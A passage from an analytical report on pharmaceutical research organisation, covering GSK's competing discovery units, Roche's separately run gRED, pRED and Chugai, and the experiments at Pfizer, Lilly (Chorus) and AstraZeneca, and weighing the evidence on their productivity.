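An executive with close ties to GSK told Senior in 2009, when the units were new, that morale was "appallingly low". Gutierrez-Ramos had lost about 75 people, or 30% of his group, and called replacing them "painful but good". Hong said that many junior staff had "change fatigue" after so many versions of the CEDDs, and that trust was lacking. These complaints are mostly about reorganisation, which would have upset people even if the new units had not competed.

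By 2011 Vallance was citing an internal survey in which fewer researchers were looking for jobs elsewhere, though GSK gave no figures. Some of the improvement may be real, but some may have come from researchers who hated the new system leaving during its first three years.

Torsoli spoke to three scientists in Solari's old unit. Malcolm Begg enjoyed knowing everybody by name, and Vikki Barrett liked having one thing to deal with instead of six. These benefits come from small size and a narrow task, which GSK could have provided without making units compete for funds. The competition worried the scientists. Alison Ford said that people felt they owned the work more, and so they feared for its future.

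Vallance knew that competition might stop the units from helping each other. "38 silos is a disaster", he told Torsoli, and he insisted that GSK didn't have silos. To encourage cooperation, GSK credited units for inventing molecules that other units took up. Three units also shared donated human lungs, which they needed within 48 hours of removal. The lungs were an easy case for cooperation, because they were scarce and would spoil, and a unit lost little by sharing them. It is less clear whether units were as open about their failures.

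GSK also lost some of its best-known unit heads to other companies. Johnson & Johnson hired Peter Lebowitz, who had run a cancer unit, and Jinzi Wu left to help found Ascletis. Vallance took the outside interest as proof that GSK had got something right. He may have been right, but giving forty people their own budgets and a public record of success also made them more visible to rivals.

### What GSK claimed for the units

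When Witty presented the review, he said GSK was on track for a 14% return on its research and development spending. Investors could check that figure and the 30 drugs for Phase IIb. According to Pink Sheet's *GSK Says R&D Productivity Up, But Story Is About Culture, Not Numbers* (2012), he also argued that the new culture mattered more than the numbers. That argument suited him, because the units had not yet had time to produce a drug.

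The 14% was a forecast that depended on future sales of drugs still in trials and on costs, which GSK had been cutting hard. BioWorld reports that research and development staff fell by 4,500, to 10,500, as the DPUs came in, and that GSK gave up 45% of its laboratory space. Lower costs could therefore have raised the forecast even if the research had not improved, and GSK could have closed laboratories without making its units compete.

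Witty also credited the DPUs with the growth of the late-stage pipeline, but most of that growth came too early for them to have caused it, and much of it may have come from other companies' drugs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Pharmaceutical Firms Widen Search for Medicines* (2012), GSK said that 60% of its drugs in late-stage trials came from other companies, up from 40% three years earlier. If that share applied to the 15 compounds then in Phase III, GSK had discovered about six of them.

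As another sign of success, Vallance told Torsoli that GSK was developing fewer experimental treatments of its own, which he said suggested that people were making hard decisions earlier. In 2003, GSK had told investors that the CEDDs were working because it had more compounds in trials. Either change could mean progress, but outsiders can't learn much from the number of compounds if a company treats a rise as success under one structure and a fall as success under the next.

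It is unclear whether GSK reached either of Witty's targets, or how the units fared in their second review, which was due around the end of 2014. The indirect evidence is discouraging. In July 2018 Keyur Parekh, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, told GSK's managers that about half of the drugs they were presenting had already featured in their 2015 presentation, and that the expected dates for proof of concept or filing had slipped by at least two or three years. Hal Barron, by then the head of research, agreed that the dates had slipped, according to GSK's transcript (2018).

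Witty's successor, Emma Walmsley, thought that few of the new drugs GSK had won approval for were commercial successes, according to BioPharma Dive. If she was right, the 14% return would have been hard to reach. Her complaint is weaker evidence about the DPUs themselves, because a drug that a DPU began in 2008 would, at the average pace, have reached the market in about 2022.

### A merger before the results were in

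GSK changed the organisation around the DPUs before it finished reviewing them. In 2011 Slaoui and Vallance merged the CEDDs with the Medicines Development Centres, which ran the large trials, to form Therapy Area Units. Each unit was responsible for a group of diseases from the first idea to the regulator's decision. According to the IN VIVO Blog, most of the new units were led by whichever of the two old heads had won the battle between them. The DPUs continued inside the new units and kept their three-year funding.

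The merger made good sense, because the old handover at proof of concept had caused trouble for years. But it spoiled an experiment, because no CEDDs were left by January 2012. Gutierrez-Ramos had told Senior that by then GSK would be able to compare stand-alone DPUs with those inside CEDDs, and units in its own laboratories with units outside. These comparisons could have been the best evidence any drug company had produced on how to organise research. One of the outside units was at Cambridge University, and Gutierrez-Ramos planned another as a new company built around three academics in Boston. Venture capitalists would share the cost, and GSK would buy them out at an agreed return.

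### Hal Barron's diagnosis

Walmsley became chief executive in 2017. In her first interview in the job, she said that GSK's scientists would no longer be "drifting off in hobbyland", a remark that Fortune calls a bit clumsy. GSK had made its scientists write business plans and defend them in front of investors, so either her criticism was unfair or the boards had approved some projects that didn't deserve funding.

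Barron joined GSK in January 2018 from Calico, a research company funded by Google. He spent about 100 days meeting staff in groups of 20 to 25, and in July he told investors what he had found. In *A new approach to R&D at GSK*, Barron (2018) listed two main faults in how GSK chose its projects. It had spread its money across too many programmes, a strategy he called "shots on goal", and it had made decisions by consensus.

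In the discussion, he said managers had shared out money too evenly, when they should have been willing to give all of it to two drugs out of ten. Few teams thought they had enough resources, despite the large total budget. After a trial's results came in, the committee responsible sometimes took a "shockingly long" time to decide what to do next, partly because nobody was clear who was accountable.

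Barron also warned against a *progression-seeking* culture, in which people advance projects on weak evidence because they are rewarded for it. He said that managers who set a goal of eight new drugs in Phase I next year will probably get eight. He preferred goals such as reviewing Phase II data within three weeks, which reward a quick answer whether it is yes or no. He also wanted GSK to celebrate good decisions that turned out badly and to stop rewarding lucky ones. Even if a new strategy doubled the usual success rate to 20%, its first three drugs would all fail about half the time.

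Barron's slides don't mention the DPUs, and many of his complaints concern large trials, which the units did not run. Two of the complaints still fit what is known about the DPUs. In the 2011 review, about 60% of the units kept roughly the same budget, which looks more like sharing out money than like venture capital, and the bonuses for passing milestones rewarded progression directly. Barron had a reason to be harsh about arrangements he had been hired to replace, but he says the themes of his criticism came from staff.

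His remedy was more ruthless than the DPUs had been. By July 2018 GSK had ended, sold or found partners for 65 programmes in a little over a year. Of these, 42 were in clinical trials, where GSK had 43 drugs left. More than 400 full-time staff moved to projects that Barron favoured. A further round of layoffs in 2019 reportedly affected 250 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GlaxoSmithKline to lay off 250 near Philly and in UK, reports say* (2019).

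Drugs still competed for money, but a central board compared them individually. A scientist whose drug lost could move to one that had won, whereas a DPU that lost its funding also lost its leader and its purpose. The central system should therefore make it easier for scientists to admit failure. John Lepore, who ran GSK's pipeline, hoped for roughly that. He told the investors that people would grow comfortable with hearing "no" once they saw that the projects that got a "yes" had the resources to succeed.

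The units lost some of their autonomy as a result. Barron told Endpoints News, "I'm going to empower people," but he meant named leaders who would make decisions within priorities set from above. Walmsley had already directed 80% of spending on pharmaceutical research to four fields.

### The end of the DPUs

GSK seems to have publicised the end of the DPUs much less than their creation, and the date is uncertain. Their second round of funding should have lasted until about the end of 2014. In Vivo's *GSK Woes Raise Big Pharma R&D Question* describes experiments with discovery units of various sizes for a decade and a half after 2000, or until about 2015, and refers to GSK's "various thwarted efforts" to raise productivity. The DPUs could plausibly have ended with Barron's new approach in 2018, but he didn't say in his plan that he had abolished them.

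Barron later left for a start-up working on ageing, and Tony Wood, who had joined GSK from Pfizer in 2017, replaced him, according to City AM's *GSK science chief to depart*. When Lepore, by then the head of research, left in 2023, GSK divided his job among four leaders, according to Scrip's *GSK Reorganizes Around Key R&D Areas As Lepore Exits*. One runs a team for respiratory disease and immunology, another for vaccines and infectious diseases, and a third for cancer. The fourth covers HIV, which GSK leaves to ViiV, a separate company with its own researchers.

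The three teams handle discovery and the earliest trials, and a separate group takes over any drug that reaches Phase II, according to Fierce Biotech's *GSK shuffles R&D as research head John Lepore heads out the door*. It is unclear whether GSK has since changed this arrangement, or whether the teams have to compete for their budgets. They broadly resemble the CEDDs of 2001, which were also large groups organised by disease that handed drugs over partway through development. GSK had abolished that handover in 2011.

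## How does Roche keep Genentech, pRED and Chugai apart?

While GSK repeatedly changed its research structure, Roche kept the same three research organisations: Genentech Research and Early Development (gRED) in South San Francisco, Roche Pharma Research and Early Development (pRED) in Basel, and Chugai. Each has its own head, and they sometimes work on the same diseases. There is no sign that Roche ever made them pitch against each other for their next few years of funding, as GSK's DPUs had to.

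### Why Roche left Genentech's research alone

Roche bought 60% of Genentech in 1990 and the rest in 1999, but soon sold some of the shares to the public again, according to the Associated Press (2009). Roche was known as a hands-off owner. In the late 1990s and 2000s, Genentech launched a series of very successful cancer drugs, including Herceptin and Avastin, according to Weintraub's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger* (2012).

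In July 2008 Roche offered $89 for each Genentech share it did not own. Genentech's directors thought this was too low, and in March 2009 the companies agreed on $95 a share, or $46.8 billion in total. *Not Business as Usual*, Genentech's own history of the deal, says that many employees expected layoffs and wondered why Roche would risk a partnership that had worked for nearly 20 years. Roche had reason to worry too, because much of the value it was buying lay in the skill of scientists who could leave. Citeline's *Roche/Genentech* describes a common belief in the industry that a hostile bid drives staff away before the buyer can finish the products it wanted.

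To reassure Genentech's scientists, Roche promised the unit in South San Francisco "operational freedom" in its first offer (Roche, 2008). The final agreement made research and early development an independent centre. CHEManager's *After Roche Merger, Biotech Tail Wags Big Pharma Dog* (2012) calls this a concession to Genentech, which feared that its best people would leave. Severin Schwan, Roche's chief executive, presented it as good management, telling BusinessWeek that most companies streamline everything after an acquisition and that "this kills innovation".

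Both explanations may be right. But if Roche had only wanted to get through the merger, it could have dropped the arrangement after a few years. Around 2018, Schwan was still telling analysts that gRED and pRED would merge only "over my dead body", according to Fierce Biotech's *Consolidate pRED and gRED R&D units?*.

### What the research organisations share

Schwan was happy to streamline the rest of Genentech. Roche combined Genentech's late-stage development and manufacturing with its own. Roche (2009) expected the merger to save $750 million to $850 million a year before tax, largely by removing duplicate work in those areas and in administration.

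Genentech's people gained some power from the merger. One bank analyst told CHEManager that it was essentially "about Genentech going global". Roche moved its American sales headquarters to Genentech's site, put Genentech's name on the drugs it sold in the United States, and ran global development from San Francisco. Hal Barron went from Genentech to become Roche's chief medical officer.

| Decision | gRED and pRED | Chugai |
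|---|---|---|
| Targets, projects and hiring | Each makes its own choices | Chugai |
| Early trials | Each runs its own | Chugai |
| Deals with outside companies | One partnering team has served both since 2018 | Chugai, with special rights for Roche |
| Large trials | A shared Roche organisation | Chugai in Japan; Roche in most other countries, if it takes the drug |
| Sales | A shared Roche organisation | Chugai in Japan; Roche in most other countries, if it takes the drug |

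gRED and pRED therefore lose control of a drug at roughly the point where GSK's CEDDs did. Thomas Schinecker, Schwan's successor as chief executive, has made the next step harder. He told investors that Roche would admit a drug to Phase III only if it cleared a bar, which takes in how convincing the data are, how likely the drug is to succeed and how much it would be worth, Fierce Biotech reported. He was responding to a slump in Roche's Phase III success rate in 2018–22. It is unclear which committee applies the bar, or how many of its members come from the research organisations. Since the bar covers the whole group, though, neither gRED nor pRED can take its own drug into Phase III just because it believes in it.

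### Chugai's outside shareholders

Genentech's independence depends on a promise from Roche. Chugai has more protection because it has other shareholders. In October 2002 Roche bought a majority of Chugai's shares and merged its own Japanese subsidiary into the company, but Chugai kept its name, its chief executive and its listing on the Tokyo stock exchange. The agreement capped Roche's holding at 50.1% for the first five years and 59.9% for the next five, according to Chugai's *Strategic Alliance with Roche*. Roche now holds 59.89% and must help keep Chugai listed.

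Roche may nominate only a minority of Chugai's directors, currently three of nine, according to Chugai's *Basic Approach* (2026). Chugai's outside shareholders also limit what Roche can ask for. If Chugai sold Roche a drug for 100 million francs less than it was worth, they would bear about 40 million of the loss. So Chugai says it charges Roche what a third party would pay, and since 2022 a committee of independent directors and auditors has reviewed large transactions between the two companies.

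The committee's scrutiny looks light because it met three times in 2025, for a total of 95 minutes. It found no transactions that harmed the outside shareholders.

Roche and Chugai each have a *right of first refusal* over the other's drugs, which means that each company must offer a drug to the other before offering it to anyone else. Chugai's right applies in Japan, and Roche's applies everywhere else except South Korea and Taiwan. Since a 2014 change to the agreement, Roche's right has covered all of Chugai's products, as Pharma Japan's *Roche Obtains First Refusal Right for All Chugai’s Products* (2014) reported. Roche decides whether to use its right at early proof of concept, when a drug has proved safe and a few patients have shown signs that it works.

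This resembles the option deals GSK made with small biotechnology firms. A Chugai scientist whose drug Roche turns down can still hope for another buyer, while a scientist in Basel cannot. Chugai also earns a steady income from selling Roche's drugs in Japan and spends some of it on its own antibody research.

### Do they compete for money?

gRED has its own budget. Richard Scheller, who led its research after the merger, said that Genentech managed its budget and drug portfolio "irrespective of the rest of Roche", according to Fierce Biotech's *Genentech insists it hasn't lost its R&D mojo*. He had an interest in stressing his independence, and he did not explain who decided how large the budget should be.

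Roche can't freely move money from Chugai to Basel, because Chugai is outside the group's cash-pooling system and must answer to other shareholders. But gRED and pRED both depend on Roche's spending on pharmaceutical research and development, which was 10.4 billion Swiss francs in 2025, according to Roche. If that total is fixed, more money for one could mean less for the other, or for the large trials that Roche also pays for from it.

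Job cuts are the best evidence of how Roche has treated gRED and pRED. In 2010 Roche set out to cut 4,800 jobs across the company. pRED lost 600 positions, and gRED was cut less. Two years later Roche closed pRED's laboratories in Nutley, New Jersey, and cut another 1,000 jobs. CHEManager argues that keeping two research units "inevitably pits the two against one another".

However, CHEManager doesn't report that gRED received the money Roche saved. It projected that each unit would have about 2,000 staff after the closure. Roche may simply have cut the weaker unit, as a company with only one research division could cut a weak department. gRED had no regular way to compete for part of pRED's budget, so Roche is at most a weak case of internal competition, and a much better example of autonomy and parallel research.

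### Two teams on the same target

For some years the scientists at gRED and pRED hardly spoke to each other about their work. Pierson (2011) reported that they went through lawyers when they needed to discuss business. Jean-Jacques Garaud, who then ran pRED, said he and his colleagues at Genentech talked about books and films instead of science. He thought Genentech was still so creative because of the separation.

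This seems at odds with Roche's promise in 2008 that the two would share chemical libraries, know-how and methods for making antibodies. In principle they could share tools without telling each other what they were using them for. But a team that keeps its projects secret also hides its failures, and around 2018 analysts at Bernstein, a brokerage, still thought Roche's units should share data better. Chugai says it refuses to divide up fields of research with Roche but exchanges information with it about current projects at an early stage.

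The secrecy also led gRED and pRED to sometimes work on the same idea. Oncology Pipeline's *Just how independent is Genentech?* gives two examples. In one, pRED created Columvi and gRED created Lunsumio, both antibodies that bring immune cells into contact with cancer cells carrying the protein CD20. Roche developed them for different kinds of lymphoma, so it had two drugs it could sell. In the other, Roche pursued two Alzheimer's drugs with the same mechanism and eventually stopped both.

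A second team working on the same mechanism helps if the first team designs a poor molecule, but not if the theory behind both molecules is wrong. Two teams that choose different targets for the same disease offer better protection against a wrong theory, and Roche has had such teams too. In 2024, gRED and pRED were each testing an antibody of this general type against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but the two antibodies targeted different proteins.

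Roche was less willing to let its units compete for the same outside drug. If gRED and pRED both wanted to license a compound from a small firm, they could bid up the price Roche paid. After the merger, each side therefore appointed one person per disease area who knew about every deal in progress. Weintraub explains that these two people decided which unit should lead. If they couldn't agree, Scheller and another executive mediated, and if that failed, the dispute went higher up. In 2018 Roche merged the two partnering teams, and the combined team now has about 140 people, according to Genentech.

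### The exception for cancer immunotherapy

In 2015 Roche found that keeping gRED and pRED apart was hindering work on drug combinations. Researchers had come to believe that drugs which block the proteins PD-1 or PD-L1, and so free the immune system to attack a tumour, would work best in combination with others, and every large company was collecting drugs to combine. Roche decided to let the two units work on combinations together, according to BioCentury's *Collaborating on combos* (2015).

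Tecentriq, Roche's PD-L1 drug, came from gRED, while pRED had immune drugs of its own that might work better alongside it. As separate organisations, each would have had only part of a possible treatment. One such pairing did not get past Phase I. Roche tested pRED's drug eciskafusp alfa with and without Tecentriq, but in its July 2025 pipeline update it listed the project among those removed from that phase (Roche, 2025).

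Columvi and Lunsumio are substitutes, because either could work if the other failed, so Roche lost little by letting two teams develop them in isolation. Two drugs that have to be given together are complements, and keeping their inventors apart could mean that nobody tests the combination. The same two organisations can have both kinds of project at once. It is unclear how Roche ran the joint work, or whether cancer scientists in the two units shared anything besides their drugs.

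### Output before and after Nutley

In early comparisons, pRED looked much weaker than Genentech. Roche's four best-selling medicines in 2011, Rituxan, Avastin, Herceptin and Lucentis, all came from Genentech and made up 55% of its pharmaceutical sales. Genentech had also produced five of the seven drugs that Bernstein considered most promising in Roche's pipeline. The older Roche laboratories had a series of expensive failures. The latest was dalcetrapib, a heart drug whose trials Roche stopped in 2012.

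A few weeks later, in June 2012, Roche announced that it would close Nutley, the 80-year-old site where its scientists had discovered Valium. Nutley's managers had been reforming the site by recruiting from universities and building ties with academic laboratories. The closure left the recruits no time to show results. One of them, Jacques Banchereau, had been head of virology discovery for only 20 months, as Weintraub reported just before the closure.

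Garaud lost his job in the same shake-up. In Pink Sheet's *Research And Early Development At Roche, A Work In Progress*, the interim head, Mike Burgess, discussed the inevitable short-term damage to productivity. Carroll's *Is Roche's pRED finally ready to step out from behind Genentech* reports that the next permanent head, John Reed, called the reorganisation "poison" and promised to stick with one research strategy. pRED's separate status had not protected it from Roche, and Schwan's rule against streamlining research had applied to the unit that was doing well.

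pRED has done better since. It produced Gazyva, a successor to Rituxan that sold slowly at first, and later Columvi. Roche's newest hit in 2024, the eye drug Vabysmo, came from Basel too, according to Scrip's *Roche Opens New Swiss R&D Center*. Roche spent 1.2 billion francs on the new centre, which brings together about 1,800 researchers. Scrip adds that the group had had less success lately in cancer. That was partly gRED's doing. Its drug tiragolumab had failed in several trials, after Roche began a huge late-stage programme on what Oncology Pipeline calls relatively little data.

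gRED's record is still longer. Besides Lunsumio and Tecentriq, it includes the lymphoma drug Polivy and Ocrevus, the first drug for one form of multiple sclerosis. Chugai's best-known contribution is Hemlibra, a treatment for haemophilia. Citeline's *Roche's pRED Leaders On Its Next Generation Of Drugs* calls both Ocrevus and Hemlibra fast-growing blockbusters, and notes that pRED helped to shape their development although it had discovered neither. A list that gives each drug to one laboratory leaves out help of this kind. It also leaves out partners, who were involved in 16 of the group's 21 new medicines over a decade, by Genentech's count.

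Recent approvals are even harder to interpret. Roche's *Innovating for a healthier future* lists four in China in 2025, of which at least two were for gRED's drugs (Lunsumio and Ocrevus) and one was for pRED's Columvi. It lists six in Japan under Chugai's name, but at least three of those were for new uses of Genentech's Tecentriq. Approvals in Japan show how well Chugai develops and sells drugs there, but are a poor measure of its own discoveries. Each unit produces too few new drugs to rank the three reliably by a single year, or even by a decade. The safest conclusion is that the large gap between gRED and pRED in 2012 has narrowed.

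### How independent is Genentech now?

In August 2024 Genentech announced that it would merge two of gRED's cancer departments, one that studied cancer cells and one that studied the cells around them. It also announced that Ira Mellman, who had led cancer immunology, would leave after 17 years. Aviv Regev, the head of gRED, said that a tumour is an ecosystem of both kinds of cell, and that many of the most interesting events happen where they meet. She made a similar case for bringing gRED's computational scientists together, saying that in the age of machine learning "it's not good to have small parts", according to Fierce Biotech's *Genentech's cancer restructure was made 'for scientific reasons'*.

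Regev's view differs from GSK's in 2008, but her argument is about scientists inside one unit, so it doesn't follow that gRED should merge with pRED. Her two cancer departments worked on different parts of the same problem, whereas gRED's and pRED's cancer researchers are closer to rivals with different ideas.

Oncology Pipeline presumed that Roche was behind the change and saw it as further evidence that Genentech's autonomy was limited. A Genentech spokesperson denied this and told Fierce Biotech (*Genentech to shut down cancer immunology research department amid broader R&D rethink*) that the decision came from Genentech's own assessment of the science. Genentech would probably say so either way. But the disappointing tiragolumab results gave gRED's own leaders a good enough reason to reorganise, and Oncology Pipeline offers no direct evidence that Roche ordered the change.

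Roche's influence is better documented outside the laboratories. Genentech cut at least 489 jobs in 2025, and its spokesperson attributed some of the cuts to changes in Roche's global manufacturing and to a Genentech team's move into a Roche team, according to Fierce Biotech's *Roche’s Genentech cut at least 489 jobs last year, new disclosure reveals* (2026).

The cuts then reached research. In June 2026 gRED laid off three vice presidents, Dunleavy reported in *Genentech executes another round of layoffs, with 3 VPs axed* (2026). One was Vishva Dixit, who had worked there since 1997 and made important discoveries about how cells die. gRED was also closing its infectious disease and physiological chemistry units and shrinking the team that runs early trials, according to Gabriel in *Genentech R&D layoffs hit top exec who’s been with the biotech*. pRED also works on infectious disease, so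 Roche will probably have less parallel research in that field, whoever made the decision.

Roche still has separate heads for gRED and pRED. Regev runs gRED, Mark Dawson took over pRED in 2026, and Levi Garraway runs late-stage development for both, according to Switzerland Omics (2026). In September 2026 Roche opened a centre in Boston for heart, kidney and metabolic diseases, with room for up to 500 people. Scientists from gRED will work there alongside Garraway's staff, from the first idea to the last trial, according to Robinson's *Roche & Genentech Open CVRM Disease R&D Centre in Boston* (2026). pRED also works on heart and metabolic diseases. At least in Boston, Roche is bringing early research closer to late development while keeping gRED and pRED separate.

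### Did separation keep Genentech productive?

Schwan was sure that without the separation Roche would not have had the pipeline it had in 2018. Bernstein analysts who spoke to him got the impression that the units would lose much of their culture and diversity of thinking under a single leadership. Consistent with this view, Genentech kept discovering important drugs after 2009, and in 2012 an analyst told CHEManager that its reputation still attracted scientists. Genentech might have lost many more scientists if Roche had moved their projects to Basel, although its own history says that many admired people left anyway.

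The most impressive figures, from 2011 and 2012, are too early to show how the 2009 arrangements affected Genentech. All four drugs that dominated Roche's sales in 2011 were on the market before Roche bought the rest of Genentech. At the average pace of 14 years from idea to launch, a project that gRED started in the month of the merger would have reached patients in 2023. The figures therefore show how good Genentech was when it still had public shareholders.

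pRED is a problem for Schwan's argument as well. It was just as separate from gRED as gRED was from it, and after Nutley closed it had about as many staff, yet for years it produced much less. If having its own head and its own projects were enough, pRED should have done well too. An obvious explanation is that Genentech had better scientists or a better method. CHEManager's account favours the method: Genentech worked out the biology of a disease before it chose a target, while Roche had often started on a drug before it understood the biology, and by 2012 Roche was beginning to copy Genentech. Roche's own research also had older troubles. In Vivo's *Restructuring Roche's R&D* blames poor productivity there on bottlenecks among its leaders, departments that pulled in different directions and obstacles to creativity.

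A defender of separation can reply that the claim is only that a merger can ruin a brilliant laboratory, not that independence will make a mediocre one brilliant. The weak years at pRED don't count against that claim, and neither does Genentech's earlier success. Testing it would require an otherwise identical Genentech that Roche had absorbed.

Genentech's later record doesn't settle the matter either. The investor Brad Loncar wrote in 2024 that its decline over more than ten years had been "sad to watch". If he is right about the decline, either separation was not enough to prevent it or Roche eroded the separation, as Oncology Pipeline argues. But some decline was likely under any owner, because Genentech became famous for an extraordinary run of drugs, and any such run depends partly on luck that a laboratory can't expect to have again.

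Roche protected Genentech because it was already successful and closed Nutley because it was not. If other buyers do the same, the research units that companies leave independent will tend to be the ones that were already good, and they will still look better than the rest even if independence doesn't help them.

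## What happened when other drug companies split up their research?

Between 2001 and 2010 Pfizer, Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca also set up small research groups with some independence, but none of them copied GSK's regular contest for funding. Pfizer's units had their own chief scientists but no set date for competing for funding again. Lilly created a group that tested drugs other people had invented. AstraZeneca set up a unit for each of several disease areas and soon made them all choose projects by the same criteria.

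### Pfizer's federation

In October 2007 Pfizer hired Corey Goodman, a neuroscientist who had co-founded two biotechnology firms, to run its new Biotherapeutics and Bioinnovation Center (BBC). The BBC worked largely on large-molecule drugs such as antibodies, while Pfizer's main research division concentrated on small molecules. Goodman ran it from the offices of Rinat, an antibody firm near San Francisco that Pfizer had bought in 2006.

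By January 2009 the centre had five units, according to IN VIVO Blog's *Welcome, Wyeth, to Pfizer's Biotech Federation* (2009). They included Rinat, CovX (a San Diego firm that attached small drugs to antibodies) and a German group working on nucleic acids. Pfizer had formed the other two, a technology centre in Massachusetts and a regenerative medicine unit in England, from its own operations. The units kept their names, and Goodman hoped none would grow beyond 150 people. Most scientists at Rinat and CovX had stayed, but both chief executives had left.

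Each unit's chief scientist had a budget, goals and milestones, but the budgets were flexible and Pfizer set up no investment boards. Goodman told Senior that meeting or missing the milestones would affect a unit's later funding. He preferred rewards to threats, however, and was designing a bonus that avoided a fault in GSK's. Scientists would be paid when somebody else wanted their drug, not when they put it into trials. For example, they would earn the bonus if one of Pfizer's business units took the drug into its final trials or if outside investors backed a company built around it. A team couldn't earn the bonus by lowering its standards. It could still oversell a weak drug to a business unit, but the business unit would have to pay for the trials.

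The units seem to have cooperated readily. In Xconomy's *San Diego's CovX and Pfizer's New Strategy For Innovation* (2008), Rodney Lappe, CovX's chief scientist, described working together as the federation's competitive advantage. CovX was linking its antibodies to molecules from Pfizer's main laboratories. Lappe had an obvious reason to praise the arrangement, but units plausibly help each other more when they aren't competing for a fixed sum.

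The federation did not last long enough for anyone to judge its drugs. In January 2009 Pfizer agreed to buy the drug company Wyeth, and Goodman predicted that some of Wyeth's biotech units would join him. In April Pfizer announced that it would instead divide research by type of molecule. Contract Pharma reported that Mikael Dolsten, Wyeth's head of research, would lead the large-molecule group, which would build on Goodman's centre. Goodman resigned the same month and declined to explain why, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer's biotech leader makes an unexplained exit*. BioCentury's *Goodman leaving Pfizer* (2009) reported that Lappe replaced him. Pfizer later put all its research under Dolsten.

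In about three years, Rinat's scientists went from an independent firm to Pfizer's main research division and then to Goodman's federation, before learning that they would join Dolsten's group. Their autonomy depended on the goodwill of whoever ran Pfizer, whereas Chugai has outside shareholders to protect it from Roche.

### Chorus, a unit that didn't need its drugs to work

Chorus, which began at Eli Lilly in 2001, takes molecules that others have invented and tries to find out, quickly and cheaply, whether they are likely to work in patients. *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2008) describes the method. The staff list the facts that would most change a drug's chance of reaching the market, such as whether it reaches its target in the body and whether it has serious side effects. They design the smallest experiments that could establish those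 facts, and revise the plan weekly or even daily as results arrive. At the end they recommend either developing the drug fully or dropping it.

Chorus values an experiment by how far it moves the estimated chance of launch, in either direction. A trial that cuts the estimate from 15% to 1% therefore counts as a success for the team that ran it. The unit expects failures and rewards them. Chorus staff are not allowed to follow a drug into later development, so their next job doesn't depend on whether it continues.

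The unit's small size also helps. In 2008 Chorus had 24 staff, 15 of them senior scientists. It also used 50 outside experts and 75 contractors, who did most of the manufacturing, safety testing and clinical work. About 80% of its spending went to this network. Each employee worked on several molecules at once, so stopping one left nobody idle. A GSK unit built around a single mechanism had much more to lose from bad results.

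Harvard Business Review gives two examples under invented names. Lilly had worked since 2001 on X32, a drug for psychosis. After three years, brain scans showed that very little reached the central nervous system, but the team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and kept going. In 2006 Lilly's managers gave X32 to Chorus, which showed within seven months that it had no benefit. Lilly had dropped the other drug, 4AB, a treatment for neurological disorders, before any human trials because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus ran several small trials, found no visual problems and some sign of benefit, and revived it. A unit paid only to stop work on drugs would have had no reason to look at 4AB again.

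The case for spending money to get answers early depends on how much late trials cost. According to Harvard Business Review, about 20% of drug candidates pass the early stage, and taking one through the late stage costs about ten times as much as testing it early. If each early test costs one unit, testing 100 drugs costs 100 units, and late trials for the 20 that pass cost 200. Letting through ten more drugs that later fail would add 100 units, as much as all the early tests.

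This caution may delay the minority of drugs that succeed. Chorus can test a drug made by a crude process that is unsuitable for large trials. If the drug works, Lilly then has to develop a proper manufacturing process, which it might otherwise have started earlier.

### How good are Chorus's results?

By the end of 2007 Chorus had taken on 19 molecules and finished work on seven, recommending four for full development and three for termination. It used a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development but supplied a substantially larger share of the drugs due to enter late Phase II. It worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost.

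*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) gives later figures for Chorus, which then had around 40 staff and 15 to 17 projects. Since 2002, Chorus had been three to ten times as productive as Lilly's traditional model. The largest gain came from a higher success rate in Phase II.

These numbers presumably come from Lilly, since no outsider would know what both processes cost. Lilly's managers also chose which molecules Chorus got. If they sent it drugs whose main uncertainty a small trial could settle, Chorus would look faster and cheaper than a department left with the harder cases. X32 was an easy case in this sense, because the discouraging brain scans already existed and only the willingness to act on them was missing. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) argues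 that central research organisations suit diseases in which even proof of concept takes a large, long trial. Chorus's method would be less useful for those diseases.

A high Phase II success rate also needs to be confirmed in later trials, and four recommended drugs were too few to do that. Lilly as a whole did badly in these years. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder count four new Lilly drugs approved by the FDA between 2006 and 2014. Lilly spent more than $10 billion on research per approved drug, the second-highest figure among 13 companies. These figures reveal little about Chorus, which was small and came too late to affect most of those drugs. They do show that a very productive unit can exist for over a decade inside a company whose overall productivity remains poor.

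One reason may be that the rest of Lilly did not welcome Chorus. Chorus did not formally compete with the main development organisation, but every drug it handled cheaply reflected badly on the usual method. Longman reports in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* that Lilly's research group was sceptical and even anxious, and that this was partly why Chorus teamed up with a venture fund to get more molecules. A unit that depends on other units for work can suffer from rivalry even if nobody has asked them to compete.

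Despite these doubts, Chorus is the most useful of the three cases because its design directly addresses progression-seeking. GSK's CEDDs had tested their own compounds, but Lilly gave the testing to people who had not invented the drug and would not develop it.

### AstraZeneca's units and the five "rights"

AstraZeneca announced its reform in January 2010. BioCentury's *I-catching R&D* (2010) describes a plan for small, near-autonomous units, each focused on a disease area, in which internal research would compete with outside opportunities for funds. Like GSK's CEDDs, the nine Innovative Medicines units, or iMeds, handled drugs from discovery to proof of concept and then passed them to a separate development group.

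The company said in its 2010 annual report that it would measure success by the number of drugs with convincing proof of concept, not by the number of candidates. This was a better target than entries into Phase I, though the iMeds, like the CEDDs, produced much of the evidence themselves.

A Portfolio Investment Board of senior managers decided where AstraZeneca's research money went. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to American investors, asked how the board chose. Lowth, AstraZeneca's finance chief, replied that the board mainly considered the likely demand for a medicine. He added that neither the company nor the board tracked research spending by project, disease area or stage.

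If so, the iMeds can hardly have competed with each other as GSK's DPUs did, because a board can't reward a unit for using money well without knowing what it spent. Lowth may have exaggerated, since the SEC wanted AstraZeneca to publish such figures and the simplest way to refuse was to say that nobody collected them. But BioCentury also describes internal projects competing with external ones, not iMeds competing with each other.

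In 2011 AstraZeneca introduced the "5R framework", a set of five questions about whether a project had the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The "right tissue" question, for example, is whether the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act. Unit heads could still propose projects, but they all had to defend them using the same five questions.

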